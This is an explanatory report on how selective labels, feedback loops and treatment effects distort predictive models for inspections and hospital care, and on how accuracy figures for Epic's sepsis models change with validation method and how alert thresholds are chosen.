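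Selective labels do more damage when the ranking determines where the next labels come from. Suppose a city has two districts, and 15% of restaurants in each have a critical violation. In past records, the rate is 20% in the first district and 10% in the second, perhaps because the first had a strict inspector and the second a lenient one. The city can make 100 visits a month and sends them all to the district with the higher estimate. After a year, 1,200 new visits have brought the first district's estimate down to about 15%. The second district's estimate is still 10% because nobody has inspected there, so the first still gets every visit, and this could continue for decades.

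The ranking sends inspectors to places with high estimates, so their visits correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low.

The remedy is to make some visits at random. If ten of the 100 monthly visits go to randomly chosen restaurants in the second district, the city has 120 results after a year. The standard error of the new estimate is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 120), or 3.3 percentage points, so the estimate will be within roughly 3 points of the true 15% about two times in three. This gain is modest. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 5 points, the gap between the true rate and the recorded one, would take about 20 months.

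Random visits also have little effect on how many violations the city finds. If the second district is as bad as the first, the ten visits find as many violations as they would have elsewhere. If its rate were 10%, the city would find one fewer violation every two months. Real models rank restaurants, not whole districts, but the same reasoning applies to any type of restaurant that usually scores low. For the same reason, a hospital with a model in use can examine a sample of patients below its threshold. Chicago could also assign inspectors at random for some visits, which would separate the effect of strict inspectors from that of dirty kitchens.

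The loop is worse if a model learns from the number of violations instead of the rate. In the example, the first district adds 15 violations to the records every month and the second adds none, so the gap keeps widening. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed how this can happen in policing, where software that learns from crimes that patrols discover can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rates are.

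Kannan and colleagues consider the risk lower in Chicago because the model only sets the order of inspections, and inspectors eventually visit every establishment. They also mention another possible loop, in which an inspector notices that a restaurant is early on the schedule, concludes that it must be risky and judges it more harshly. But their main argument depends on the city completing its inspections, and in 2015, the model's first year, it did not. Besides the missed visits to high-risk and low-risk establishments, the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that about a fifth of medium-risk ones, such as grocery stores, did not get the single visit they were due. In its *OIG Follow-Up Report on CDPH Food Establishment Inspection Audit*, the office later concluded that the health department had begun to correct the problems. While the backlog lasted, an establishment that the model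 ranked low might not be inspected, which would leave it without a label.

### What complaints add

Complaints can reveal violations at restaurants that inspectors have not visited, but they also reflect the prejudices of the people who complain. Kannan and colleagues cite research from another part of the country in which residents were more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) found that using consumer reviews to target inspections could disproportionately harm Asian restaurants.

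Suppose two restaurants are equally clean, but one gets three times as many complaints. Inspectors visit it more often and therefore find more violations there. The next model is then trained on these official citations, which don't show that customers' complaints determined where the inspectors went.

Chicago left complaint-driven inspections out of its training data to avoid this bias. It kept complaints about sanitation near the restaurant as a variable, though with a small weight. This seems a sensible compromise, because ignoring complaints altogether would mean losing warnings about real hazards, and the city can still respond to each complaint without training its model on the results.

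### Places missing from the list

Random visits help only if the city knows which properties it could inspect. Atlanta's fire department inspected 2,573 commercial properties a year and knew there were others. Each month its inspectors received a list of the properties they had inspected in the same month a year earlier. New properties were added mostly when an inspector happened to notice them while driving to another job.

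In *Firebird*, Madaio, Zhang and colleagues (2016) looked for the missing properties by combining business licences, liquor licences, childcare records and Google's listings of places. They found 19,397 properties of types that the department already inspected. Some types were vague, such as "miscellaneous business service", so they also made a shorter list of 6,096 that were more likely to need a visit. Only 186 of the city's 507 vehicle repair shops had been on the department's list.

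Madaio and colleagues also built a model to predict fires. Its label avoids one of Chicago's problems, because the department records a fire whether or not it had inspected the building. But the model could score only 5,022 of the 8,669 properties on the current and shorter lists, so a department that worked only from the ranking would never reach the other 42%. Those properties had no match in the data behind the model, partly because city departments did not share building numbers or write addresses in the same way.

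The list also included businesses that had recently closed, which made up 15 of the 69 highest-scoring properties the department sent inspectors to. The inspectors found 48 violations at the others. The department did not give the same attention to a comparison group of lower-scoring properties, so these results do not show how much the scores helped.

Chicago's fire inspections have a similar gap. In October 2025 the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General reported in its *Audit of the Chicago Fire Department's Annual Fire Prevention Inspections and Tests* that the department had no complete inventory of the buildings it must inspect every year. Staff knew of specific buildings that had never had an annual inspection because they were missing from the database. The database also listed buildings that no longer existed, and some staff checked Google Maps before setting out.

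Of the 59,313 buildings and tenant spaces that the auditors examined, inspectors had visited 16.8% in the year to November 2022 and had not visited 47.1% for at least five years. These figures overstate inspection coverage, because the auditors counted only places inspected at least once since 2011, to be sure the places existed.

The audit also found that the department had not inspected residential buildings of more than three storeys for decades, because it believed the Department of Buildings was doing so. The Department of Buildings told the auditors that it does not check compliance with the fire code. The fire department disputes the finding and maintains that the municipal code makes the other department responsible for those inspections and the inventory. Either way, a model trained on fire inspection records would have almost no data on Chicago's residential towers, and the lack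 of recorded violations could make them look safe.

### The Santa Clara study

Inspection records also go out of date. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, tried to supplement them with online reviews written between visits. They used 9,505 routine inspections in Santa Clara County, California, and looked closely at eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. They report that inspection history alone anticipated none of the closures, and that adding recent reviews anticipated seven, an average of 117 days in advance.

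Their risk score for a restaurant t days after its last inspection is:

risk = (100 − last score) × e^(−0.01t) + points for recent reviews

A language model reads each new review on Google Maps or Yelp and decides whether it describes a safety risk. Reports of illness or pests add the most points. A single review usually counts for less than a third of its full value, unless the restaurant's last inspection score was below 90 or the review is both severe and clear. Reviews from before the last inspection do not count, because an inspector has since checked the kitchen. An early version got some of these dates wrong, and Bhat and colleagues report that the mistake made the warning for one restaurant look 100 days longer than it was.

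Seven of the eight closed restaurants had scored below 90 at their last inspection. A rule that flags every score below 90, which the study uses elsewhere as a comparison, would have flagged all seven. This weakens Bhat and colleagues' argument that no choice of settings would have let a model based on inspection history catch the eight closures. The first part of the formula also lowers risk as time passes. A restaurant that scored 82 starts with 18 points and has only 3 after six months, even without a new inspection. Chicago's model instead raises a restaurant's risk as the time since its last inspection grows.

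The study also tested the formula, without reviews, on 7,953 later inspections across the county.

| Schedule | Share of sites visited | Share of major violations found | Average days to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait first | 100% | 89.7% | 330 |
| Last score below 90 | 36% | 65.0% | 312 |
| Formula without reviews | 30% | 49.0% | 261 |

Bhat and colleagues emphasise that the formula found violations 69 days sooner on average than the longest-wait schedule. However, the formula's schedule visited only 30% of sites, while the longest-wait schedule visited all of them. The formula's average excludes the major violations it missed, which were about half of the total. A fair comparison would stop both schedules at 30% of sites. The formula also gives its highest scores to recently inspected restaurants. If the study counts days from the previous inspection, as averages of around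 300 days suggest, the formula would look faster simply because it sends inspectors back sooner.

The formula is better than choosing sites at random, since visiting a random 30% of sites would find only about 30% of the violations. But the score-below-90 rule found slightly more violations per site visited, and staff can apply it without a computer.

The evidence for using reviews comes from very few restaurants. The final system caught seven of the eight that closed, so its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. It also flagged two of six comparison restaurants that never closed. Bhat and colleagues report a precision of 0.78, meaning that seven of its nine flags were for restaurants that closed, but more than half of the restaurants in that sample closed, a far higher share than in a real county. If 10 restaurants in 1,000 closed because of vermin, a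 system that caught seven-eighths of them and flagged a third of the others would raise about 340 flags, and fewer than 3% would be for restaurants that closed. Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the weight for reviews using the same eight closures on which they tested it.

Earlier research on reviews had a similar weakness. Hartman's review cites a study of Seattle restaurants that claimed 82% accuracy in predicting inspection results from Yelp reviews. Altenburger and Ho reanalysed the Seattle data in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (2019) and found that this result depended on using only restaurants with very high or very low scores. Across all inspections, reviews did not significantly improve on predictions from inspection history. The Santa Clara study likewise compares closed restaurants with some of the county's cleanest.

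FINDER, a Google system that looks for people who visit a restaurant and later search for symptoms of food poisoning, provides better evidence that outside information can help. Kannan and colleagues report that in Chicago, between November 2016 and March 2017, 52.3% of the inspections it prompted found a violation, compared with 22.7% of routine inspections. These results come from actual visits rather than a reordering of old records. But FINDER prompted inspections at only 132 establishments, and it can flag a restaurant only after customers fall ill.

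Bhat and colleagues point out another difficulty in judging their system's false alarms. The system flagged two comparison restaurants, and one of them later raised its inspection score from 84 to 100. The reviews may have been wrong, or the owner may have read them and cleaned the kitchen, but the closure records would look the same either way.

### When treatment removes the outcome

Hospitals face this problem with nearly every patient, because responding to warnings is their job. In an invented example, 100 patients a year arrive with a particular pattern of blood results, and 40 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. A model puts their risk at 40%, above the hospital's 20% threshold for an alert. Nurses respond to the alerts, and only 10 patients deteriorate. The hospital retrains the model on that year's records, and the new version puts the risk for the same blood results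 at 10%, so these patients no longer trigger an alert. If the early treatment stops with the alerts, 40 patients deteriorate the following year, including 30 whose deterioration the treatment would have prevented.

The retrained model's figure of 10% was correct under last year's care. But nurses need to know what will happen if they do nothing more, and the records no longer contain enough untreated patients to estimate that.

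This can also happen with a first model, because its training data comes from patients whom doctors were already treating. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care they received there made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

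Fire inspections may have the same effect on Atlanta's model. If inspectors regularly visit nightclubs and get their owners to clear blocked exits and fix bad wiring, nightclubs will have fewer fires, and a model trained on fires will rank them lower.

In these cases, acting on a high predicted risk makes the prediction look wrong. If staff instead respond by withholding treatment, they can make the prediction look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used in this way can harm patients and still appear to predict well. In one of its examples, radiotherapy may help most against fast-growing tumours, which also kill soonest.

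Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. Within a year, 60 of the first group and 30 of the second die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 60% risk of death for the first group and 30% for the second. The hospital then decides to withhold radiotherapy from patients whose predicted risk is above 50%, to spare them the side effects.

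| | Deaths, fast-growing tumours | Deaths, slow-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Only patients with a predicted risk below 50% have it | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. More of the patients it ranked as high-risk have died, so it now better separates patients who die from those who survive. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was improving.

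The same danger arises when a hospital takes patients off a list because they seem beyond help, as it might with the first patient in the earlier four-patient example. That judgement may be sound if it comes from a doctor who knows that no treatment is left to try, but if it is based on a predicted risk of death, the patient's death without treatment will seem to confirm it.

Checking calibration would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 60 deaths and 80 patients died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for the treatment decision, because it has not changed what happens to patients. But a loss of calibration does not show whether the change was good or bad. In the blood-test example, the model predicted that 40 patients would deteriorate and only 10 did, because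 using the model saved the other 30.

To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to record what staff did after each score as well as what happened to the patient. It can also include records from before the alerts began when it retrains the model, although these become less useful as patients and treatments change. Mass General Brigham's trial of its sepsis model produced similar records by storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. The alerts could not have affected those patients' outcomes, but ordinary treatment still did, so even these records do not show what would have happened without treatment.

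## Measuring accuracy before use

A hospital that buys a predictive model usually gets accuracy figures from the company that built it. Those figures come from other hospitals' patients, and the company chose how to calculate them. Independent researchers have tested both versions of the Epic Sepsis Model at many hospitals and by several methods, and their results show how much the patients and the method matter.

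### Version 1

Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found the AUROC of 0.63 described earlier. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the stays. At the hospital's own alert threshold, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%, with alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Staff who answered every alert would have found about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it, and two-thirds of sepsis cases would have raised no alert.

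Results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other conditions of very sick people. The AUROCs for each hospital, which Patel and colleagues obtained, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so one hospital's result could be a poor guide to another's.

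### Before the doctor suspects

Many accuracy tests count an alert as a success if it came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis, even if the doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because treatment had begun.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study kept the same scores but changed the cut-off time after which predictions no longer counted. The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.

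| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the definition. Among single orders, excluding predictions made after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this as the model giving higher risk scores to 53% of the patients who got sepsis. More exactly, if one patient with sepsis and one without were picked at random, the patient with sepsis would have the higher score 53% of the time.

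Part of the fall comes from predicting earlier, with less information. The median patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 on meeting the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of Epic's drop would probably have happened even if its model had used no data on what doctors were doing. The simple model was also about as accurate as Epic's.

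The method may slightly understate the accuracy of both models. Each patient's score is the highest one recorded up to the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of 5 hours, but patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave them many more chances to record a high score. An AUROC below 0.5 is more likely to come from something like this than from a score that falls as the risk of sepsis rises.

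### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested retrained versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare results across the health systems, they found the cutoff score at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

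| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, for sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and threshold. The researchers ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. This comparison is fairer than setting version 2's results beside the AUROC of 0.63 from the 2021 Michigan study, because that study defined sepsis differently.

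The same score can mean different things in different places. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A higher AUROC also does not always mean a higher PPV. MetroHealth's AUROC was 0.92 and Oregon's was 0.85, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was over three times as common there.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while fewer than half did at Michigan and Oregon. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within one hospital group. For sepsis within the next eight hours, they reported an AUROC per prediction of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where many patients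 already have abnormal readings.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore a patient's scores during the first hour until a complete blood count is back, because the scores vary too much without one. The study excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and before the blood count was back, since they had no usable score.

The reported sensitivity therefore covers only the cases that remain. Of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan, the study excluded about 30, and the model flagged 60% of the other 70, or 42. Its sensitivity across all cases was therefore 42%. The same calculation gives about 51% for Oregon, 54% for Emory and 48% for MetroHealth. Leaving these patients out is reasonable for judging the scores, but a hospital planning its sepsis care needs to know how many patients will fall ill before they have a score. Some of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival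 that nobody needed an alert. The hospital can also reduce the number who fall ill before they have a score by running blood counts faster.

Version 2 does much better than version 1 at predicting sepsis before clinicians act. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss, but their evidence is weaker than it appears because their version of the Sepsis-3 definition dates onset from the first culture or antibiotic. Removing predictions made after those orders therefore removes almost nothing. When they instead removed predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That may be partly because sepsis was more common among the patients in that comparison, and there is some sign of this in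 their other results, but it remains somewhat doubtful whether version 2 has fixed the problem.

Doctors might also want to act well before a patient meets the definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At Emory, the median correct alert came 1.9 hours before onset, about five hours later than the clinicians' average. Clinicians answering a survey about sepsis probably think of it sooner than they would on a busy ward, so the true gap may be smaller.

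### Counting patients and counting predictions

At Michigan, the PPV was 13% per visit and 2% per prediction for the same model, patients and threshold. In an invented example of how this happens, a model scores three patients every four hours, and the hospital's threshold is 25. A prediction counts as correct if the patient develops sepsis within eight hours.

| Hour | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
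|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, sepsis at hour 24 | 30 | 28 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Patient B, home by hour 8 | 5 | 8 | | | | |
| Patient C, no sepsis | 20 | 22 | 27 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

To count per patient, the analyst gives each person one score. Patient A's is 40, the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis. The others get their highest score of the whole stay, which is 8 for B and 27 for C. Patient A has the highest score of the three, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. Two patients reach the threshold and one of those two has sepsis, so the PPV is 50%.

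To count per prediction, the analyst judges each of the 14 scores separately. Sepsis follows within eight hours of two of them, patient A's scores of 15 and 40. Four scores reach the threshold and sepsis follows one of them within eight hours, so the PPV is 25%. Pairing each of A's two scores with each of the other 12 makes 24 pairs, and A's score is higher in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Patient A explains most of the change. Her alerts at hours 0 and 4 came too early to count, so the per-patient calculation leaves them out, but the other calculation counts them as false alarms. Her low score at hour 16, previously hidden by her later score of 40, now counts as a miss. Patient C stayed longer than B and now contributes six scores to B's two.

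A hospital that puts patients on a sepsis watchlist once per stay should look at the per-patient figures. If nurses have to respond each time an alert appears, the per-prediction figures will be much closer to what they experience.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. The hospitals had not retrained version 2 on their own patients, and clinicians could not see its scores. The researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

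The AUROC was 0.86 when counted per patient and 0.62 when counted per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for each true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient AUROC does not match any coherent clinical decision, because it compares the eight hours before sepsis in one patient with the entire stay of another. They expect this to make the model look more accurate than it is. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. But the comparison can make a model look less accurate than it is where patients without sepsis stay for days, as they did in Kamran and colleagues' data.

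### How much the time windows matter

The gap at Tufts is far larger than in the other two studies of version 2.

| Study | AUROC per patient or visit | AUROC per prediction | Time allowed for sepsis to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8 hours |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 4 hours |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | 12 hours |
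| Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 0.72–0.83 | Rest of the stay |

The length of the window cannot explain the difference, since Dutta and colleagues also used eight hours. The lack of local training may explain some of it, but seems unlikely to explain the whole gap of 0.24, because the Tufts model did about as well per patient as the retrained ones.

The method of averaging probably matters more. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and calculated an AUROC. They then averaged the hourly results, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. The other studies appear to pool all predictions. Under pooling, a model can raise its AUROC by scoring new arrivals above patients on their third day, because new arrivals are at more risk (72.4% of the Tufts cases began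 within 12 hours). Some credit for this seems fair, since a hospital deciding whom to see at 3 p.m. has both kinds of patient, but staff can know that new arrivals are at higher risk without using a model.

The choice of window has an even larger effect on PPV. At MetroHealth, the PPV per prediction was 2% for sepsis within 4 hours, 5% within 12 hours and 24% for the rest of the stay. The alerts were the same, but sepsis had more time to occur in the longer windows, so a hospital can't learn much from a PPV without knowing its time window.

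The Tufts AUROC of 0.62 therefore probably understates how well version 2 performs in general. The PPV of 4% is much easier to believe, because Wong and colleagues found PPVs of 2% to 5% over 4- and 12-hour windows at all four of their health systems.

### Muting repeat alerts

Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Suppose an alert sounds at 10 p.m., the nurse finds nothing wrong, and the software mutes further alerts for that patient until 6 a.m. The patient's score climbs again at 2 a.m., when an alert would have been useful, but the software stays silent. The patient meets the definition of sepsis at 7 a.m. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within eight hours, the 10 p.m. alert counts as false because it came nine hours ahead.

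When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silence the alerts that matter. That is plausible, but 0.53 is a poor guide to what staff would experience. Muting depends on a single alert threshold, whereas the AUROC covers all thresholds, so the result depends on how the analyst treats the muted scores. Excluding them removes many of the highest scores from the data. A nurse who responded to the first alert would also still know about the patient while later alerts were muted.

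A more useful test would switch muting on and count how many patients with sepsis had at least one alert in time to help, and how many alerts each nurse received per shift. Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false.

### Results by age, sex and race

An average can hide groups of patients for whom the model works badly. Tuttle and colleagues give per-patient results at the threshold of 25.

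| Group | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.3% | 62.0% | 87.6% | 14.5% | 0.86 |
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 0.75 |
| Men | 3.8% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 15.6% | 0.86 |
| Women | 2.9% | 58.9% | 88.7% | 13.4% | 0.86 |
| White | 3.9% | 63.1% | 84.7% | 14.3% | 0.84 |
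| Black | 1.9% | 59.7% | 94.0% | 16.3% | 0.89 |
| Asian | 2.9% | 59.1% | 88.3% | 13.2% | 0.85 |
| Other | 2.1% | 56.7% | 93.8% | 16.7% | 0.90 |

Accuracy varies most with age. The threshold flagged nearly a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but it missed 35 of the 54 cases in patients under 34. With so few cases, the true sensitivity in this younger group could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Patients over 69 accounted for more than half of all cases, and the AUROC within that age group was only 0.75. Part of the overall AUROC of 0.86 must come from giving older patients higher scores than younger ones, which requires only their dates of birth.

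The researchers describe performance as similar between racial groups. Sensitivity and PPV were similar, but the model flagged 15.3% of White patients without sepsis and 6.0% of Black patients without it. White patients may have been older on average, which could explain the gap, and results for each race within each age group would show whether it does. At the four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, with no other large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

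### Silent running

Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested version 2 by silent running, which means switching a model on in the live record system but hiding its scores from clinicians.

A silent run is more realistic than a test on old records, because the model can use only the data that have reached the system by then. Old records may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample rather than the later time the laboratory reported it, so a model tested on them may seem to give earlier warning than it could in practice.

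Measuring accuracy before clinicians see the alerts also stops the alerts from influencing the outcome they are supposed to predict. Suppose a doctor sees an alert for a patient with failing kidneys and orders a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. Those orders count as suspected infection under Sepsis-3, so the patient may now meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert looks correct even if there was no infection.

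Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which took place after version 2 had gone live. They could not switch the alerts off because the hospitals relied on them. The sepsis rate did not change when version 2 replaced version 1, which is reassuring. But staff were already getting alerts from version 1, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect that both versions share.

### Epic's figures and outside tests

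Patel and colleagues looked for every published outside test of Epic's predictive tools between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering over 2.3 million patients and pooled the results for the five tools with at least two studies.

| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | AUROC from Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| End-of-life care index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
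| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Epic's figures were higher in every case, though the difference for the deterioration index was trivial. Patel and colleagues conclude that no tool had an AUROC above 0.79, but this is true only of the tools with pooled results. Two others were each evaluated in a single study. One had an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting admission from the emergency department, and the other had 0.89 for predicting death in intensive care.

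The pooled figure for sepsis deserves less weight than a sample of 922,754 patients would normally get. Two of the three studies cover overlapping periods at the University of Michigan, so the figure probably counts many hospital stays twice. The third is the nine-hospital study, whose results varied so widely that an average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before using it, budget for a full local test and consider retraining it on their own patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits to retrain version 2.

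An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies tested first-generation models, that outside researchers had since validated the current sepsis model at four health systems, and that Epic already tells customers to test and adapt its models locally.

The reply is fair about version 2, which is more accurate, but less helpful to the many organisations still using version 1 in 2025. The four-system study also supports Epic less than the spokesperson implied, because it found many false alerts and large differences between hospitals.

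### The equivalent test for inspections

An inspection department can run a similar but simpler test. Because it knows roughly how many visits it can make, it can count the violations found within that number instead of using the AUROC. If inspectors can reach only 300 of 1,000 restaurants, the department can measure what share of all violations are at the 300 that the model ranks first.

To measure a model's accuracy before use, a department fits it to inspections before a certain date and tests it on later ones. The department uses the model to rank the later sites, takes as many from the top as inspectors can visit, and counts the violations. Then it does the same with a simple rule that staff could apply without a model. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 restaurants have a critical violation.

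| How the city picks 300 restaurants | Violations found | Share of all violations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45 | 30% |
| Most violations at the last inspection | 75 | 50% |
| Predictive model | 84 | 56% |

The model finds nearly twice as many violations as random visits, but only nine more than the simple rule, and that difference may be due to chance. Suppose both lists include 59 of the violations, while the model alone finds another 25 and the rule alone another 16. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. The city would need a longer test before paying for the model.

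Comparing a model with a simple rule is important because the rule can perform better. In Santa Clara County, inspecting restaurants that had scored below 90 uncovered slightly more major violations per site visited than using the researchers' formula did.

The ranking should also use only information that the department has when it draws up the list. Chicago's model requires the identity of the assigned inspector and the high temperature on the day of the visit, which a manager planning next month's inspections does not have. Similarly, a blood culture order is not available to a sepsis model until a doctor already suspects sepsis.

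The test also needs a result for every site on the list, so past inspections are enough only if they covered nearly all the sites. Otherwise, the department can inspect a random sample of sites and run the comparison on those, with the budget reduced in proportion.

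## Setting the threshold

Accuracy tests show how a model performs at each threshold, but somebody still has to choose one. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also sends staff on more needless visits. Hospitals and public bodies can choose in three main ways: by matching the number of alerts to the time staff have, by requiring that a minimum share of real cases be caught, or by weighing the harm of a needless examination against the benefit of examining a real case.

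### Capacity, sensitivity or harm

A hospital whose nurses can examine 50 extra patients a day can use last year's scores to find the threshold that would have flagged about 50 a day. This method requires no judgement about how bad a missed case is, and it spares staff from alerts they have no time to answer. Inspectors do the same when they work down a ranking until they run out of visits.

But the number of alerts varies from day to day. If alerts arise independently, a threshold that averages 49 alerts a day will produce more than 50 on about two days in five. Keeping that to one day in 20 requires a threshold that averages about 40, which leaves nurses with time to spare on most days. A flu outbreak would make the daily number vary more.

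A threshold based on capacity depends on how many staff are available rather than how ill the patients are. If the hospital loses two nurses and raises the threshold to match, some patients who would have had a visit last month no longer get one, although they are just as ill.

Fixing a minimum sensitivity avoids this. A hospital that commits to flagging at least 60% of deteriorating patients cannot quietly lower its standard when it is short of staff, and the target is easy to explain. A sensitivity target also transfers between hospitals better than a score threshold does, since four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on Epic's sepsis model to reach 60% sensitivity. But the target does not limit the workload, and raising it can triple the number of flags, as it did for Kotula and colleagues' ward model. A city would also struggle to set such a target for restaurant inspections,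 because it does not know how many violations it has missed.

Neither method answers the question of how many needless examinations one real case is worth. The third method starts there.

### The harm-based rule

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being a real case. Examining a real case brings a benefit B, and examining anyone else does harm H, which includes the nurse's time and the patient's lost sleep. The expected gain from an examination is:

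pB − (1 − p)H

The examination is worthwhile if this is more than zero, so pB must be greater than (1 − p)H. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of finding a real case (B) is 19 times the harm of a needless examination (H), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A manager can estimate this ratio by asking clinicians how many needless examinations they would accept to find one more real case. An answer of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and an answer of 99 gives 1%.

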